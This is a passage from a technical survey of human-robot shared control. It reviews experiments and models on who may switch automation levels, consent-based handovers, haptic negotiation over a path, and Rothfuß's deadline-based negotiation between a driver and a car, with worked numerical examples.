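For the first test, Chiou and colleagues used a simulated arena of 11 by 13.5 metres. Participants had to drive the robot from one end to the other and back, quickly and without collisions. The robot and the operator each got into difficulty twice. In one area, artificial noise in the laser readings impaired the navigation. In another, the experimenter put ten cards next to the operator, who had to say whether the two drawings on each card showed the same object from different angles. The cards had priority over the driving.

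Sixteen people drove the robot under mixed initiative and under robot initiative, in varying order. Under robot initiative, only the program could switch the level of automation. All sixteen had driven the same course under human initiative seven months earlier.

| Average per run | Human initiative | Robot initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time (seconds) | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
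| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for ten cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Reported workload | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative was 44 seconds faster than human initiative, and participants found it less demanding. Both differences are statistically significant, but the differences in collisions are not. When either version of the program did the switching, people finished the cards about as fast as they did without a robot to look after (34 seconds). Most said informally that they had trusted the program to get the robot moving again if they neglected it.

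However, everyone had driven under human initiative first, so practice could explain part or all of these gains. The comparison between robot and mixed initiative is more reliable because the order of those two varied. Participants were 18 seconds faster when they could also switch, although they reported slightly more workload. Chiou and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned by then when switching helped on this course. If so, experienced operators benefit most from being allowed to switch.

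The operator and the program had an equal right to change the level of automation, but the operators made most of the changes. Under mixed initiative, the program made 1.3 of the 13.6 changes per run, and with four of the sixteen participants it made none. People who had switched often under human initiative also did so under mixed initiative (correlation 0.85), but frequent switching was not associated with better driving. Since about three changes were enough when the program was on its own, many of the operators' changes probably came from habit or temperament.

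### Twelve operators in a real building

The second experiment took place on a floor of the computer science building at the University of Birmingham, on weekends and out of hours. Twelve volunteers, eight of them from the first experiment, each controlled a real Pioneer robot from another room, driving it through a corridor, two offices and an open space. At three points they had to stop and memorise a hazard sign and a victim, which was either living (a toy meerkat) or dead (a teddy bear). They then had to draw what they had found and the robot's path on a paper floor plan.

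An unmapped box narrowed the door of one office, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had poor Wi-Fi. Each person drove once by joypad alone, once under human initiative and once under mixed initiative. The order varied, so practice could not favour any mode.

| Average per run | Teleoperation only | Human initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
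| Reported workload | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of level | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human initiative was significantly faster than pure teleoperation, by 38 seconds. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The three conditions did not differ measurably in errors on the floor plan.

The fair comparisons in the two experiments favour the human's right to switch over the robot's. Operators drove faster when both they and the program could change the level of automation than when only the program could. Compared with letting only the operators switch, letting the program switch too brought no demonstrable gain, and the average time was 22 seconds worse. Twelve people are too few to rule out a benefit, and neither experiment included the situations in which the robot's right should matter most, such as a lost connection or an injured operator. For an alert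 operator with a working link, the case for mixed initiative was still unsettled in 2019.

### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues think mixed initiative did poorly in the real building because the operator and the program kept reversing each other's changes, which they call conflict for control. Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read the letters, though the agreed stopping point was the centre of the room. Others were slowly steering past the box. In both cases, the robot fell behind the expert's schedule, so the program switched to autonomy and the robot headed for the centre of the room. The operator, who hadn't finished, switched back, but the robot was still behind schedule, so the program could soon switch again.

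The disagreement was about where the robot should go or how to get there, but either side could change only who was driving. The program had no information that the operator's goal had moved from the centre of the room to the sign, and pressing the button did not provide it. The rule about reversing covers one situation in which slow progress is deliberate, but there are no doubt many others, such as reading a sign.

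The couple of seconds during which the program cannot switch did not prevent the conflict, since the conflict lasted longer than that. But they give the operator a practical advantage, because the joypad button works at once, while the program has to wait and then accumulate a large error again. A persistent operator will therefore do most of the driving, with interruptions. Neither the operator nor the program has final precedence in this design, and unlike at the junction, no deadline forces a decision.

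The figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Under mixed initiative, the program made 3.4 of the 15.1 changes and the operator made the other 11.7, which is 2.6 more than under human initiative. We would expect such an increase if operators reversed most of the program's changes. But in the simulation, operators also made about two more changes than under human initiative, even though the program made only 1.3 changes that they could reverse.

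In the real building, runs in which the program made more changes tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.68). The conflict could have slowed the runs, or the program could have intervened more often when people were driving badly. Participants' comments somewhat support the first explanation. Many generally trusted the program but felt it was intrusive at times and kept them from driving freely. Some considered it unnecessary because they could easily press the button themselves.

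Rothfuß classifies the switcher as a case of equal authority and reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that the switcher intrudes less than earlier designs but can still lead to continual switching, because it leaves the underlying conflict unresolved.

Missing information is an old problem in traded control. In 1997, *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, pointed out that a robot that gets control back from a human has no record of what the human has changed or which parts of the task are done. Chiou and colleagues propose supplying more information, by predicting where the operator is heading or detecting whether the operator is tired or busy. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) takes this approach, with a switcher that uses information about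 the operator and adjusts its switching rules to the situation. Chiou and colleagues also suggest that the program should explain its switches, and that the operator and the program should negotiate instead of overriding each other, an idea that Rothfuß later put into practice with Chiou.

### Asking for consent

Better information would prevent some conflicts, but an operator and the software can have the same information and still disagree about the risk. *Addressing agent disagreement in mixed-initiative traded control for confined-space manufacturing* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2017) therefore deals with the disagreement directly. It studies a robot arm that has to insert a peg into a hole in a cramped space, such as the inside of an aircraft wing. The arm doesn't drive anywhere, but the question of who controls it is the same.

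Owan (2019), in *A Learning Approach for Extending Human-Robot Collaboration to Manufacturing-Specific Tasks*, explains how the arm's software decides whether to be in control. The software maintains 500 guesses about the position of the hole, each weighted by how well it fits the camera images. It estimates the probability of a collision by adding up the weights of the guesses for which the peg would hit the material around the hole. If this probability is at most 0.2, the software is ready to take or keep control. If the probability is higher, the software tries to hand control to the operator. The rescue robot's program, by contrast, reacts only after progress has slowed.

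A conflict can arise when the software and the operator each try to hand control to the other. The software estimates a high risk and passes control of the arm to the operator, who isn't ready and passes it straight back. Without a rule for this case, control alternates between them at high frequency, and so do the commands the arm receives.

In Owan's procedure, a change of control begins when one side proposes to take control or give it up. Control changes hands if the other side consents within a fixed time. This time limit can differ between the partners, because the software needs long enough to finish its calculations and the human needs long enough to understand the situation. If consent doesn't come in time, the system follows a contingency procedure that the designer has chosen for that case. The arm may hold its position, return to a safe starting point or stay locked until an operator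 has checked it. Control may also stay where it was or be transferred by force. Allowing forced transfers in only one direction, for example from machine to human, prevents them from alternating endlessly.

According to Rothfuß, the automation gives up its proposal or its resistance after fixed times, so the human ends up leading. This fairly describes the forced change from machine to human, but the general procedure is more open. It can rank the two partners, and then a change against the other's will happens only if the higher-ranking partner wants to take control. A higher-ranking human can always take the arm from the software but cannot make the software take it back, so in the terms used here, the human has final precedence only about taking control.

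In 300 tests, trading control in this way was faster than teleoperation under normal conditions. It also succeeded more often than the automation alone when the lighting was poor or when the camera detected a hole that wasn't there. Overall, Owan reports that locating the hole took half as long as with teleoperation.

The two kinds of camera trouble show why both the operator and the software need the right to make proposals. In poor light, the estimated risk rose above 0.2 in every test run, so the software could detect the problem. Owan chose this threshold because it separates poor light from the other two conditions, which means it does not detect false holes. With a false hole, the software can estimate a low risk and still be wrong, and the operator presumably has to notice the error.

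If the rescue robot had used this procedure, an operator reading a hazard sign could have ignored the proposal to switch to autonomy and carried on. But the procedure treats silence as a refusal, so the robot would also not have switched if the operator had fainted. The rescue robot was allowed to switch by itself in large part because operators are sometimes unable to respond. A designer who wants the robot to take over in those cases needs a way to tell an operator who disagrees from one who can't respond.

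### Asking questions

Around 2002, Fong, Thorpe and Baur described "collaborative control" in *Robot as Partner*. Under this approach, a mobile robot sends its operator questions while it works. If its sensors give conflicting readings about an obstacle ahead, for example, it can send the operator a camera image and ask whether to drive on. Without help, the robot can wait, perhaps indefinitely, make a detour that may be unnecessary, or drive on and risk damage.

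The system had about thirty types of message. Some of the robot's questions concerned safety, as when it stopped because it might roll over and asked for help. Others concerned the task, such as whether a moving object was an intruder that the robot should follow. Each question had a priority, an expiry time and a required level of expertise, so the system could choose which questions to put to which operator. If the operator didn't answer, whether on purpose or not, the robot could raise its own level of automation and carry on.

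The robot could also weigh an answer against other factors, depending on what it had stored about the operator's expertise and accuracy. This gives the robot some authority, but Fong and colleagues stop short of equality and describe robots as partners "(if not as peers)". Only the operator could give commands, though the robot could ask questions, discount the answers and continue without one.

Such questions address the cause of a disagreement, whereas changing the level of automation does not. If the robot in Birmingham had been able to ask "Are you still heading for the centre of the room?", one tap could have prevented several rounds of switching. But answering takes the operator's attention. In a study where people explored a cluttered area with a robot, novices said that the dialogue helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts also found that it kept them involved, but they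 were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering. Different people gave quite different answers to the same question, and questions without enough detail were hard to answer. Fong and colleagues add that a system whose division of labour constantly changes is difficult to test, because the conditions under which an error occurred are hard to recreate.

The same distinction applies to people who help driverless vehicles remotely. A helper who only answers the vehicle's queries is an adviser, much as in collaborative control, provided the vehicle may discount the answers. If the vehicle must follow the helper's instructions, the helper is the leader, however rarely they step in.

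### Takeovers as a game

Recent theoretical work asks when a change of control is worthwhile for both sides together. *Flip Co-op*, the 2025 paper in which Banik and Hovakimyan treat takeovers as a game, divides time into steps. At every step, the human and the automation each choose whether to act, which means to request or accept a change of control, or to stay idle. The outcome depends on who is in control at that moment:

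| Who acts | Human in control | Automation in control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Human keeps control | Automation keeps control |
| Automation only | Human keeps control | Automation keeps control |
| Human only | Human keeps control | Human takes over with probability p |
| Both | Automation takes over | Human takes over |

The probability p represents uncertainty about the human. Banik and Hovakimyan call the authority in their model asymmetric, with the human ranking higher, as the table shows. The automation can never make a change alone, not even to give up control. It can only decline control when the human wants to hand it over. The human can take over alone, at least with probability p. This is not equal authority by the standard of the expert-guided switcher, where either side can change the level at will.

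Both players want to minimise the same cost, which combines how badly the machine performs over time with a penalty for each act of switching. Suppose the human is in control, and the remaining drive would have a cost of 10 if that continued and 7 under the automation. If acting adds 1 for each player, a change gives a total of 7 + 1 + 1 = 9, so both should act. If the automation's figure were 9 instead of 7, the total would be 11 and both should stay idle. Banik and Hovakimyan derive such rules for machines with linear dynamics and quadratic costs and apply them to a vehicle that follows a path, where the best moments for a takeover differ between straight and curved stretches.

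The shared cost function leaves out most of what went wrong in Birmingham, because an operator who wants to read a sign and a program that steers for the centre of the room are minimising different things. The paper's extension allows the goals to differ to some degree, but it requires a single function that captures both players' incentives. To write that function, somebody would have to know that the operator cares about the sign.

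Even when the human and the automation have identical goals, they can fail to make a worthwhile change. In the example where switching would lower the cost from 10 to 9, suppose that both are idle. If only one acts, the switch doesn't happen and the cost rises to 11, so neither has a reason to act alone. Banik and Hovakimyan describe their solution, in which both act, as the unique Nash equilibrium, but in their table of costs, both staying idle is also an equilibrium. To reach the better equilibrium, the human and the automation have to act in the same step, which requires some signal between them, such as a proposal or a question.

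## Agreeing on a path through force

Two people carrying a table through a doorway seldom discuss every step, because each can feel through the table where the other is pushing. A person and a robot holding the same object, wheel or handle can also signal to each other through force, without a question or a proposal on a screen. They usually have to agree on a path, which belongs to the trajectory level, and they have to do so while the object is already moving.

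### What a force can convey

From the direction and strength of a push, a partner can feel which way the other side wants to go and how insistent they are, but not why. Someone who pulls the table to the left may have seen a step or may just want to put it down. Rothfuß compares force with explicit channels such as a tablet. Force is already part of the task, so nobody has to build a separate channel, but it carries less information and the partner has to interpret it.

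A simple way to interpret a push is to treat the partner as a spring that pulls the object towards a target with a force equal to the spring's stiffness times the distance to the target. Suppose the object is at 5 m and the partner pushes forwards with 20 N. With a stiffness of 10 N/m the target is at 7 m, but with 20 N/m it is at 6 m. A single force reading is therefore consistent with both a mild partner with a distant target and an insistent partner with a near one. A second reading at 5.5 m would show which is correct, because the mild partner would push with 15 N and the insistent one with 10 N, provided that the partner has not changed their mind in the meantime.

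*Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning*, the Karlsruhe paper with the communication-loop test, avoids the ambiguity by assuming that each side already knows how insistent the other is. Its method starts with a guess ŵ of the partner's target, calculates the force û that a partner with this target would apply, and corrects the guess by the difference from the measured force u:

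$$\hat w_{k+1} = \hat w_k + P\,(u_k - \hat u_k).$$

For example, with the spring of 10 N/m, a gain P of 0.05 and an object that stays at 5 m, a first guess of 5 m implies no push. The measured 20 N therefore raises the guess by 1 m, to 6 m. The next guesses are 6.5 and 6.75 m, approaching the true 7 m.

Partners could state their targets more exactly by typing them in, but the same paper argues that stating a path on a separate device is an extra task for someone busy moving an object, and may make them slower or more prone to errors. People also tend to plan a movement while making it, so they may find it hard to say where they are going. Abbink and colleagues had recommended the opposite in 2018, a channel as direct as possible that bypasses the machine's slow dynamics.

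### How pairs of people settle a conflict

Most of the evidence that force is enough to reach an agreement comes from pairs of people. Groten (2011), in *Haptic Human-Robot Collaboration*, had pairs move an object along a path together. The partners either only saw the effect of each other's actions or also felt each other's forces. For comparison, people did the task alone with the full mass or half of it. Groten also created three situations with increasing conflict between the partners' path preferences.

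Groten separates the force that moves the object from the force that the partners exert against each other. If one pushes right with 10 N and the other pushes left with 4 N, 6 N moves the object and 4 N on each side cancels out. She concludes that feeling the partner's force lets two people negotiate what each intends. Her results suggest that cancelled force, which looked like pure waste on the accelerator pedal, can also be a form of communication.

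*Improving Human-Computer Cooperation Through Haptic Role Exchange* (2023) summarises an experiment by Groten and colleagues in which partners following a path could agree, disagree or remain passive. Disagreement increased their physical effort and worsened their performance. Feeling each other's forces increased the effort further but improved performance, so the extra effort seems to have been worthwhile. But an earlier study by the same group had conflicting results, so the benefit may depend on the task.

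Groten distinguishes physical dominance, which concerns moving the object, from cognitive dominance, which concerns the joint decision. This matters for equal authority because the partner who does most of the pushing may not be the one who chooses the path. She also examines how a person's dominance changes between partners and derives guidelines for robots from the range she found in people. A robot with a fixed level of dominance would differ from a human partner in this respect.

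Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) provide independent evidence in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*. Pairs made a perceptual judgement together while a haptic link connected their movements. The linked pairs were more accurate than their better member alone, and five times faster than pairs who communicated explicitly. The researchers attribute this to force conveying how confident each partner is. Their explanation is close to the argument for equality at the junction. But two people judging the same thing probably express confidence in similar ways, and a designer would have to build that way of expressing confidence into a robot.

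Driving is a harder test because it leaves so little time to agree. In *A Steering Experiment Towards Haptic Cooperative Maneuver Negotiation* (2018), Rothfuss, Grauer and colleagues linked two steering wheels by force feedback and had pairs of people take evasive action in situations designed to make them disagree. According to Rothfuß's thesis, the pairs were generally able to resolve these conflicts. He cites a similar result from a study in which a person acted as the driver assistance system, and he also cites a study of couples walking hand in hand through a Christmas market.

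Opposing forces do not always indicate a conflict. Reed and Peshkin (2008), in *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, observed that pairs exerted a steady force against each other. They compare this to a person tensing opposing muscles, which stiffens a limb and helps it withstand disturbances. A robot that treats every opposing force as disagreement would therefore sometimes give way to a partner who only wants to hold the object steady. The pairs did, however, lack an effective joint strategy against brief disturbances.

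Pairs of people can also divide the work by specialising in different roles. In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007) replaced one partner with a robot that played one of the typical roles, and expected the person to take on the complementary role. The participants believed they were working with another human, but they did not specialise. Reed and colleagues infer that people negotiate their roles very subtly.

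### Robots that help more when both agree

Mörtl, Oguz and colleagues tried a simpler rule for a robot and a person who handle an object together. The robot gradually contributes more force while both push the same way, and withdraws when they push in different directions. Rothfuß reports that this improved the pair's objective performance, but participants found the changes in force hard to understand.

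The complaint is plausible, because if the robot withdraws when a person changes direction, the object becomes harder to move at just that moment. The person can't tell from the force alone whether the robot disagrees, has misunderstood or has run into something. A later version tried to recognise the person's intention and had similar results. The researchers then added a statistical model of human motion, and the robot became more reserved or more dominant depending on how uncertain the model's predictions were and how risky the action was. In an experiment, this version was more helpful and reduced the person's effort.

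Thobbi and colleagues based the shift on the robot's confidence instead. Their robot lifted a table with a person and had two controllers, one that reacted to the person's movement and one that anticipated it. The robot's confidence in its prediction influenced which controller was in charge. This too improved the pair's performance.

A robot that withdraws from every conflict leaves the human in the lead. Suppose a table on wheels needs a push of 40 N to keep moving, and the person and the robot supply 20 N each. At a fork in the corridor, the person pushes left while the robot's plan leads right. If the robot reduces its force by 5 N every second, it stops pushing after four seconds and the table goes left, even if the robot's map shows a locked door there. The map affects how heavy the table feels for a few seconds, which may make the person reconsider, but it doesn't change the outcome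 if they keep pushing. Rothfuß therefore classifies such designs as dynamic authority assignment rather than equal authority.

Kheddar asked in 2011, in the subtitle of *Human-Robot Haptic Joint Actions*, "Is an Equal Control-Sharing Approach Possible?" In his model, each partner has a way of behaving as leader and a way of behaving as follower, and blends the two with a weight that can change at any time. In its simplest form, a partner's command is

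$$u = \alpha\, u_{\text{leader}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{follower}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Each partner has a separate weight, so the two need not add up to one. If both weights are 1, both partners lead and may push against each other. If both are 0, each waits for the other to start. The model allows equality but does not ensure it, because who leads depends on the rule that changes the weights. For example, if the robot's α drops whenever the person resists, the person leads again. Kheddar called his model speculative, and Rothfuß notes that it came without an implementation or results.

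Oguz and colleagues (2012) built a haptic game in which the machine did not always give way. A person and a computer player exchanged forces and earned rewards that depended on whether they acted cooperatively or selfishly. The computer player could concede early, concede late or mirror the person's actions. People could recognise these behaviours, and found it easier when they could feel the forces. So people can understand resistance through force if it follows a consistent pattern. Rothfuß counts the game as a case of equal authority but objects that it is a series of separate decisions and does not model how two partners gradually reach agreement on a single decision.

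### Stiffness as insistence

A robot can also vary how firmly it holds to a path without changing the path. In *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, Izadi and Ghasemi (2020) simulate a steering wheel that a driver and a motor turn together. They model the driver and the motor each as a spring and a damper attached to an intended steering angle. People stiffen or relax their arms by changing their grip, using one hand or two, or tensing their muscles. The controller similarly changes the motor's stiffness and damping.

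Leaving out the forces from the road and the gearing, a wheel between two such springs comes to rest at the average of the two intended angles, weighted by stiffness:

$$\theta = \frac{K_H\,\theta_H + K_A\,\theta_A}{K_H + K_A}.$$

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The driver tries to turn the wheel 10° to the left, and the automation tries to turn it 10° to the right. If both are equally stiff, the wheel stays at 0° and the car drives into the obstacle. *Role Negotiation in a Haptic Shared Control Framework* (2016) describes this situation, where both partners see the obstacle but choose different ways around it, and warns that simply adding their commands is most likely dangerous. Equal stiffness is the worst arrangement here. If the motor is three times as stiff as the driver's arms, the wheel turns 5° to the right, and if it is a third as stiff, the wheel turns 5° to the left.

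Izadi and Ghasemi's controller chooses the stiffness and damping by minimising three quantities over the next stretch of driving: the distance between the wheel and the driver's intended angle, the distance between the wheel and the automation's intended angle, and the torque between driver and automation, which measures their disagreement. The driver in the example, with an arm stiffness of 0.2 Nm per degree, has to apply 2 Nm when both are equally stiff, 3 Nm against the stiffer motor and 1 Nm against the softer one. When the automation gives way, two of the three quantities therefore shrink, and only the wheel's distance from the automation's intended angle grows. Penalising disagreement thus favours the driver unless the designer gives the automation's target enough weight to compensate.

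The paper simulates a cooperative and an uncooperative driver, each with control passing towards the human or the automation. When the automation acts as an autopilot handing over control, it becomes softer and the disagreement shrinks. When the driver's steering is insufficient to avoid the obstacle, the automation becomes stiffer and gains control. Both partners can act on the wheel throughout, but which one prevails depends on the mode and the weights the designer has chosen. The simulation did not include real drivers, who might respond to a stiffer wheel by tensing their arms as well.

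### Moving the targets instead of the object

As long as two partners keep different targets, changing their stiffness only determines where they end up pushing against each other. Schneider and colleagues at Karlsruhe therefore let the targets change. In their 2022 work on cooperative trajectory planning, a robot accompanies patients to examination rooms. The patient and the robot may start with different paths and go through an agreement process until they share one. For safety, the patient must not move the robot's arm, so the patient communicates wishes through a separate interface, and the robot responds by moving.

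*Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* (2025) compares three ways of communicating in a simulation where a person and a robot arm have different targets for a 100 kg object. The robot carries the object's weight. Along one axis, the person's target is at 5 m and the robot's is at 10 m. Without an agreement, each keeps pushing with about 10.7 N.

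To reach an agreement, each side moves its target w towards its estimate of the other's, at a speed proportional to the gap:

$$\dot w_H = -0.12\,(w_H - \hat w_A), \qquad \dot w_A = -0.12\,(w_A - \hat w_H).$$

The gap is 5 m at the start, so with correct estimates each target starts moving at 0.6 m/s. The targets slow down as the gap closes, and the gap halves about every three seconds. Both targets settle at 7.5 m. The object follows, and the opposing forces disappear.

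| Route | How the person conveys the target | How the robot conveys the target | Agreed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate interface | Separate interface | 7.50 m |
| 2 | Separate interface | Force | 7.40 m |
| 3 | Force | Force | 7.32 m |

The partners reached an agreement by all three routes. Force alone shifted it by only 18 cm from the exact midpoint, which suggests that a separate interface may be unnecessary. The shift comes from the first seconds, when the estimates are still wrong. By the second route, the estimate of the robot's target took about ten seconds to match the true value. Until then it was too low on balance, so the modelled person gave way too little while the robot conceded at the normal rate. The procedure does not reverse these concessions once the estimate is correct. A partner who is slow to make their target clear through force can therefore end up with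 an agreement slightly further from that target.

In a comparison run with the human as leader, only the robot's target moved, at a rate of 0.25, and it matched the person's after about 20 seconds. Between equals who know each other's targets, the gap closes at almost the same rate, 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. The simulation therefore gives no reason to expect agreement between equals to be faster or slower than following a leader.

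Schneider and colleagues describe these results as a proof of concept. The modelled person uses the correction formula to work out the robot's target and knows exactly how the robot weighs error against effort, something a real person doesn't know. The first route also assumes that both partners state their targets perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that people may not follow their consensus rule, and that a person unhappy with the result would presumably keep pushing. They name a study with human participants as the next step.

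Agreement on the midpoint also follows from giving both sides the same rate. If the person's rate were 0.06 and the robot's 0.18, the targets would meet at 6.25 m, three times as close to the person's original target as to the robot's. Neither the rates nor the midpoint reflects who has better information or more to lose. If there were an obstacle in the middle, both partners would still agree on a path that hits it. If the person never changes their target, their rate is zero and the robot's target moves all the way to theirs, so a robot that always moves towards its partner can be equal only to someone who does the same.

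## Negotiating towards a deadline

A driver and a car that disagree about turning left or right cannot compromise the way two partners moving a table can, so one of them has to give way at some point. The adaptive negotiation model in Rothfuß's thesis treats this as bargaining with a deadline. Both sides first propose their favourite option, then less attractive ones as time runs out.

The model adapts negotiation theory, which mostly deals with computer programs that bargain over, for instance, supply contracts or how ships should avoid a collision. Such programs can exchange offers rapidly, and their designers can specify in advance what happens if the talks fail. People make few offers, at irregular moments, and nobody can program them to accept a fallback. *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* (Rothfuss, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) therefore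 drops the usual turn-taking and lets either side make an offer at any time. Its method for learning how the human negotiates performed poorly when the partners communicated little. *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues, 2020) replaces that method and adds a way for the machine to adapt.

### Offers that stay on the table

Each partner first ranks the options by utility, a number that measures how good an option is for that partner. Rothfuß calculates it from several scores between 0 and 1, each with its own weight. For example, a route might score 1 for saving fuel and 0.2 for saving time. A partner who gives fuel a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3 values this route at 0.76, while one with the opposite weights values it at 0.44. Partners can also disagree because they have different information about the same route.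 No partner may value two options equally, because the order of its offers would then be unclear.

Both partners begin by proposing their favourite. They can add further offers later but cannot withdraw any. Each partner also has a target utility, which is the least it will currently settle for. The target starts at the utility of the favourite, u_max, and falls to zero at the deadline T:

$$u(t) = u_{\max}\left(1 - \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}\right).$$

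The concession rate ε determines how early the target falls. With ε = 1, it falls steadily and reaches half its initial value halfway to the deadline. With ε = 2, it is down to 29% by then, while with ε = 0.2 it is still at 97% and falls mostly near the end.

A partner proposes an option as soon as its target has fallen to that option's utility u. Solving the formula for the time gives

$$\frac{t}{T} = \left(1 - \frac{u}{u_{\max}}\right)^{\varepsilon}.$$

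A partner accepts once the other has offered an option that the partner ranks at least as high as their own latest offer. This includes earlier offers, which remain open. Both partners offer options from most to least preferred, so they agree as soon as both have offered the same one.

### Three options in ten seconds

Suppose a human and a machine have ten seconds to choose between A, B and C. The human's utilities are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. The machine's are 1 for C, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. The formula gives the times, in seconds, at which each side proposes each option:

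| Option | Human, ε = 0.5 | Human, ε = 0.2 | Machine, ε = 1 | Machine, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| C | 8.9 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the human's rate is 0.5 and the machine's is 1, the machine proposes B after 3 seconds. The human declines because B is worse for them than their latest offer, which is still A. At 6.3 seconds the human's target reaches 0.6, the human proposes B too, and they agree on it.

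If the human takes a harder line, with a rate of 0.2, they would not offer B until 8.3 seconds. At 7 seconds the machine proposes A, which the human has been offering since the start, so the human gets their favourite without conceding anything.

If the machine also uses a rate of 0.2, they agree on B again, but at 8.3 seconds instead of 6.3. In general, multiplying both rates by the same factor changes when offers appear but not their order, so only the ratio of the rates affects which option they agree on. In this example, the human gets A if the human's rate is less than 0.39 times the machine's, and the machine gets C if the human's rate is more than 5.4 times its own. Anything in between leads to B. The machine has to be so much firmer than the human to get C because C is nearly worthless to the human, who proposes it very late.

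The human could therefore gain by changing only their own rate from 0.5 to 0.2, so the original pair of rates was not a Nash equilibrium. The concession curve describes how people give way, and following it is not necessarily a partner's best strategy. Banik and Hovakimyan, by contrast, derive their takeover strategies from an equilibrium.

### What the timing of an offer reveals

When both rates are the same, the partner who would lose a larger share of its best utility by accepting an option proposes that option later, as with the bus and the truck. This no longer holds when one side becomes less willing to concede. In the second case above, the machine gives up 70% of its best utility so that the human doesn't have to give up 40%.

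Timing also stops reflecting the stakes if the utilities don't measure them. In Rothfuß's driving simulator, the car rescales the utilities at every junction so that its best road has a utility of 1 and its worst 0. If there are only two roads, the second-best always has a utility of 0, so the car insists on its best road until the deadline whether the other would take two seconds or two minutes longer. A formula in the thesis's appendix avoids this by dividing the shortest travel time by each road's travel time. A road that takes 5% longer then has a utility of about 0.95, and the car proposes it early.

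Even with well-chosen utilities, a single offer is ambiguous, because a late offer can come from someone with a lot to lose or from someone who is just stubborn. If the human proposes B at 6.3 seconds, they may have a utility of 0.6 for B and a rate of 0.5. A utility of 0.37 with a rate of 1, or a utility of 0.9 with a rate of 0.2, would produce the same timing.

### Learning the human's concession rate

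The machine tries to resolve the ambiguity with Bayesian updating. It starts from a list of hypotheses about the human, each a combination of a concession rate and weights in the utility function, and considers all of them equally likely. It then repeatedly compares what each hypothesis h predicts with what the human is currently offering:

$$p_{\text{new}}(h) = \frac{p(h)\,L(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,L(h')}.$$

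L(h) is 1 if the hypothesis predicts the human's current offer and 0 if it doesn't. The machine's estimate is the average over all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

To see how this works, assume that the machine already knows the human's utilities for A, B and C. It considers the six concession rates that the car in Rothfuß's simulator used:

| Hypothesis about ε | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
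|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human should propose B at (s) | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The initial estimate is 0.6, the average of the six possible values. After five seconds without an offer of B, the machine can rule out 0.9 and 1.1, and the estimate falls to 0.4. After six seconds it can also rule out 0.7, which lowers the estimate to 0.3. If the human then proposes B at 6.3 seconds, only 0.5 remains possible. The machine can therefore learn from silence as well as from offers, which helps when people make few offers.

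In the example, however, the machine has already proposed B, so the human's offer reveals the rate but also ends the negotiation, and the machine can use the rate only in the next round. The machine learns even less from a harder negotiator. If the human has a rate of 0.2, they agree on A after 7 seconds, before the human has made a second offer, so the machine can conclude only that the rate is below 0.39.

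Ordinary hesitation can also mislead the method. If a person with a rate of 0.5 taps B half a second late, at 6.8 seconds, the machine has already ruled out 0.5. The remaining hypotheses, 0.1 and 0.3, do not yet predict B, so the machine rules them out too and none is left. Rothfuß therefore gives every hypothesis a little probability back before each update. Redistributing 10% of the total worked well in his experience. He also considered replacing the strict yes-or-no test with a bell curve, which tolerates small deviations but learns more slowly.

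A more basic problem arises if the machine doesn't know the human's utilities. With three options, it observes at most two informative times per round, when the human proposes B and when they propose C, but it has to infer three numbers: the concession rate and the relative utilities of B and C. For any concession rate, some pair of utilities fits the observed times perfectly, so the times alone cannot identify the rate. Rothfuß avoids this by assuming that the machine knows which considerations matter to the human, such as the delay at the junction and the time to the destination, and has to estimate only their weights. A driver who avoids the left turn because of a bad experience there would not fit any of the machine's hypotheses.

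More expressive offers can help. In one version of the model, each partner attaches one of three levels of importance to an offer, so three options allow nine messages. Oddly, the formula raises the level as the partner's target approaches its next-best option. A partner therefore signals the greatest importance just before conceding, which would give anyone who knew the formula a reason to wait a little longer.

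### Hard on the soft, soft on the hard

Once the machine has estimates of the human's rate and utilities, it can calculate the whole negotiation in advance for any rate of its own. It looks for the rate that maximises

$$u_f \cdot \beta^{\,t_f},$$

where u_f is its utility for the predicted agreement and t_f the time until that agreement, here as a fraction of the deadline. The designer chooses β between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the machine more patient.

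In the three-option example, with β at 0.8 and the human's rate at 0.5, agreeing on B at 6.3 seconds is worth 0.7 × 0.8^0.63 = 0.61 to the machine. If the machine lowers its rate to 0.09, it holds B back until the human proposes C at 8.9 seconds, which is worth 1 × 0.8^0.89 = 0.82. The machine should therefore use the lower rate. The quicker compromise would be worth more to the machine only if the designer set β below 0.26.

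Against a very stubborn human, the same calculation makes the machine give way sooner. Suppose the machine can choose only rates between 0.1 and 0.5, as in the driving simulator, and the human's rate is below 0.039. They will agree on A whichever rate the machine chooses, so it chooses 0.5 and gives way at 8.4 seconds, instead of at 9.6 seconds with a rate of 0.1.

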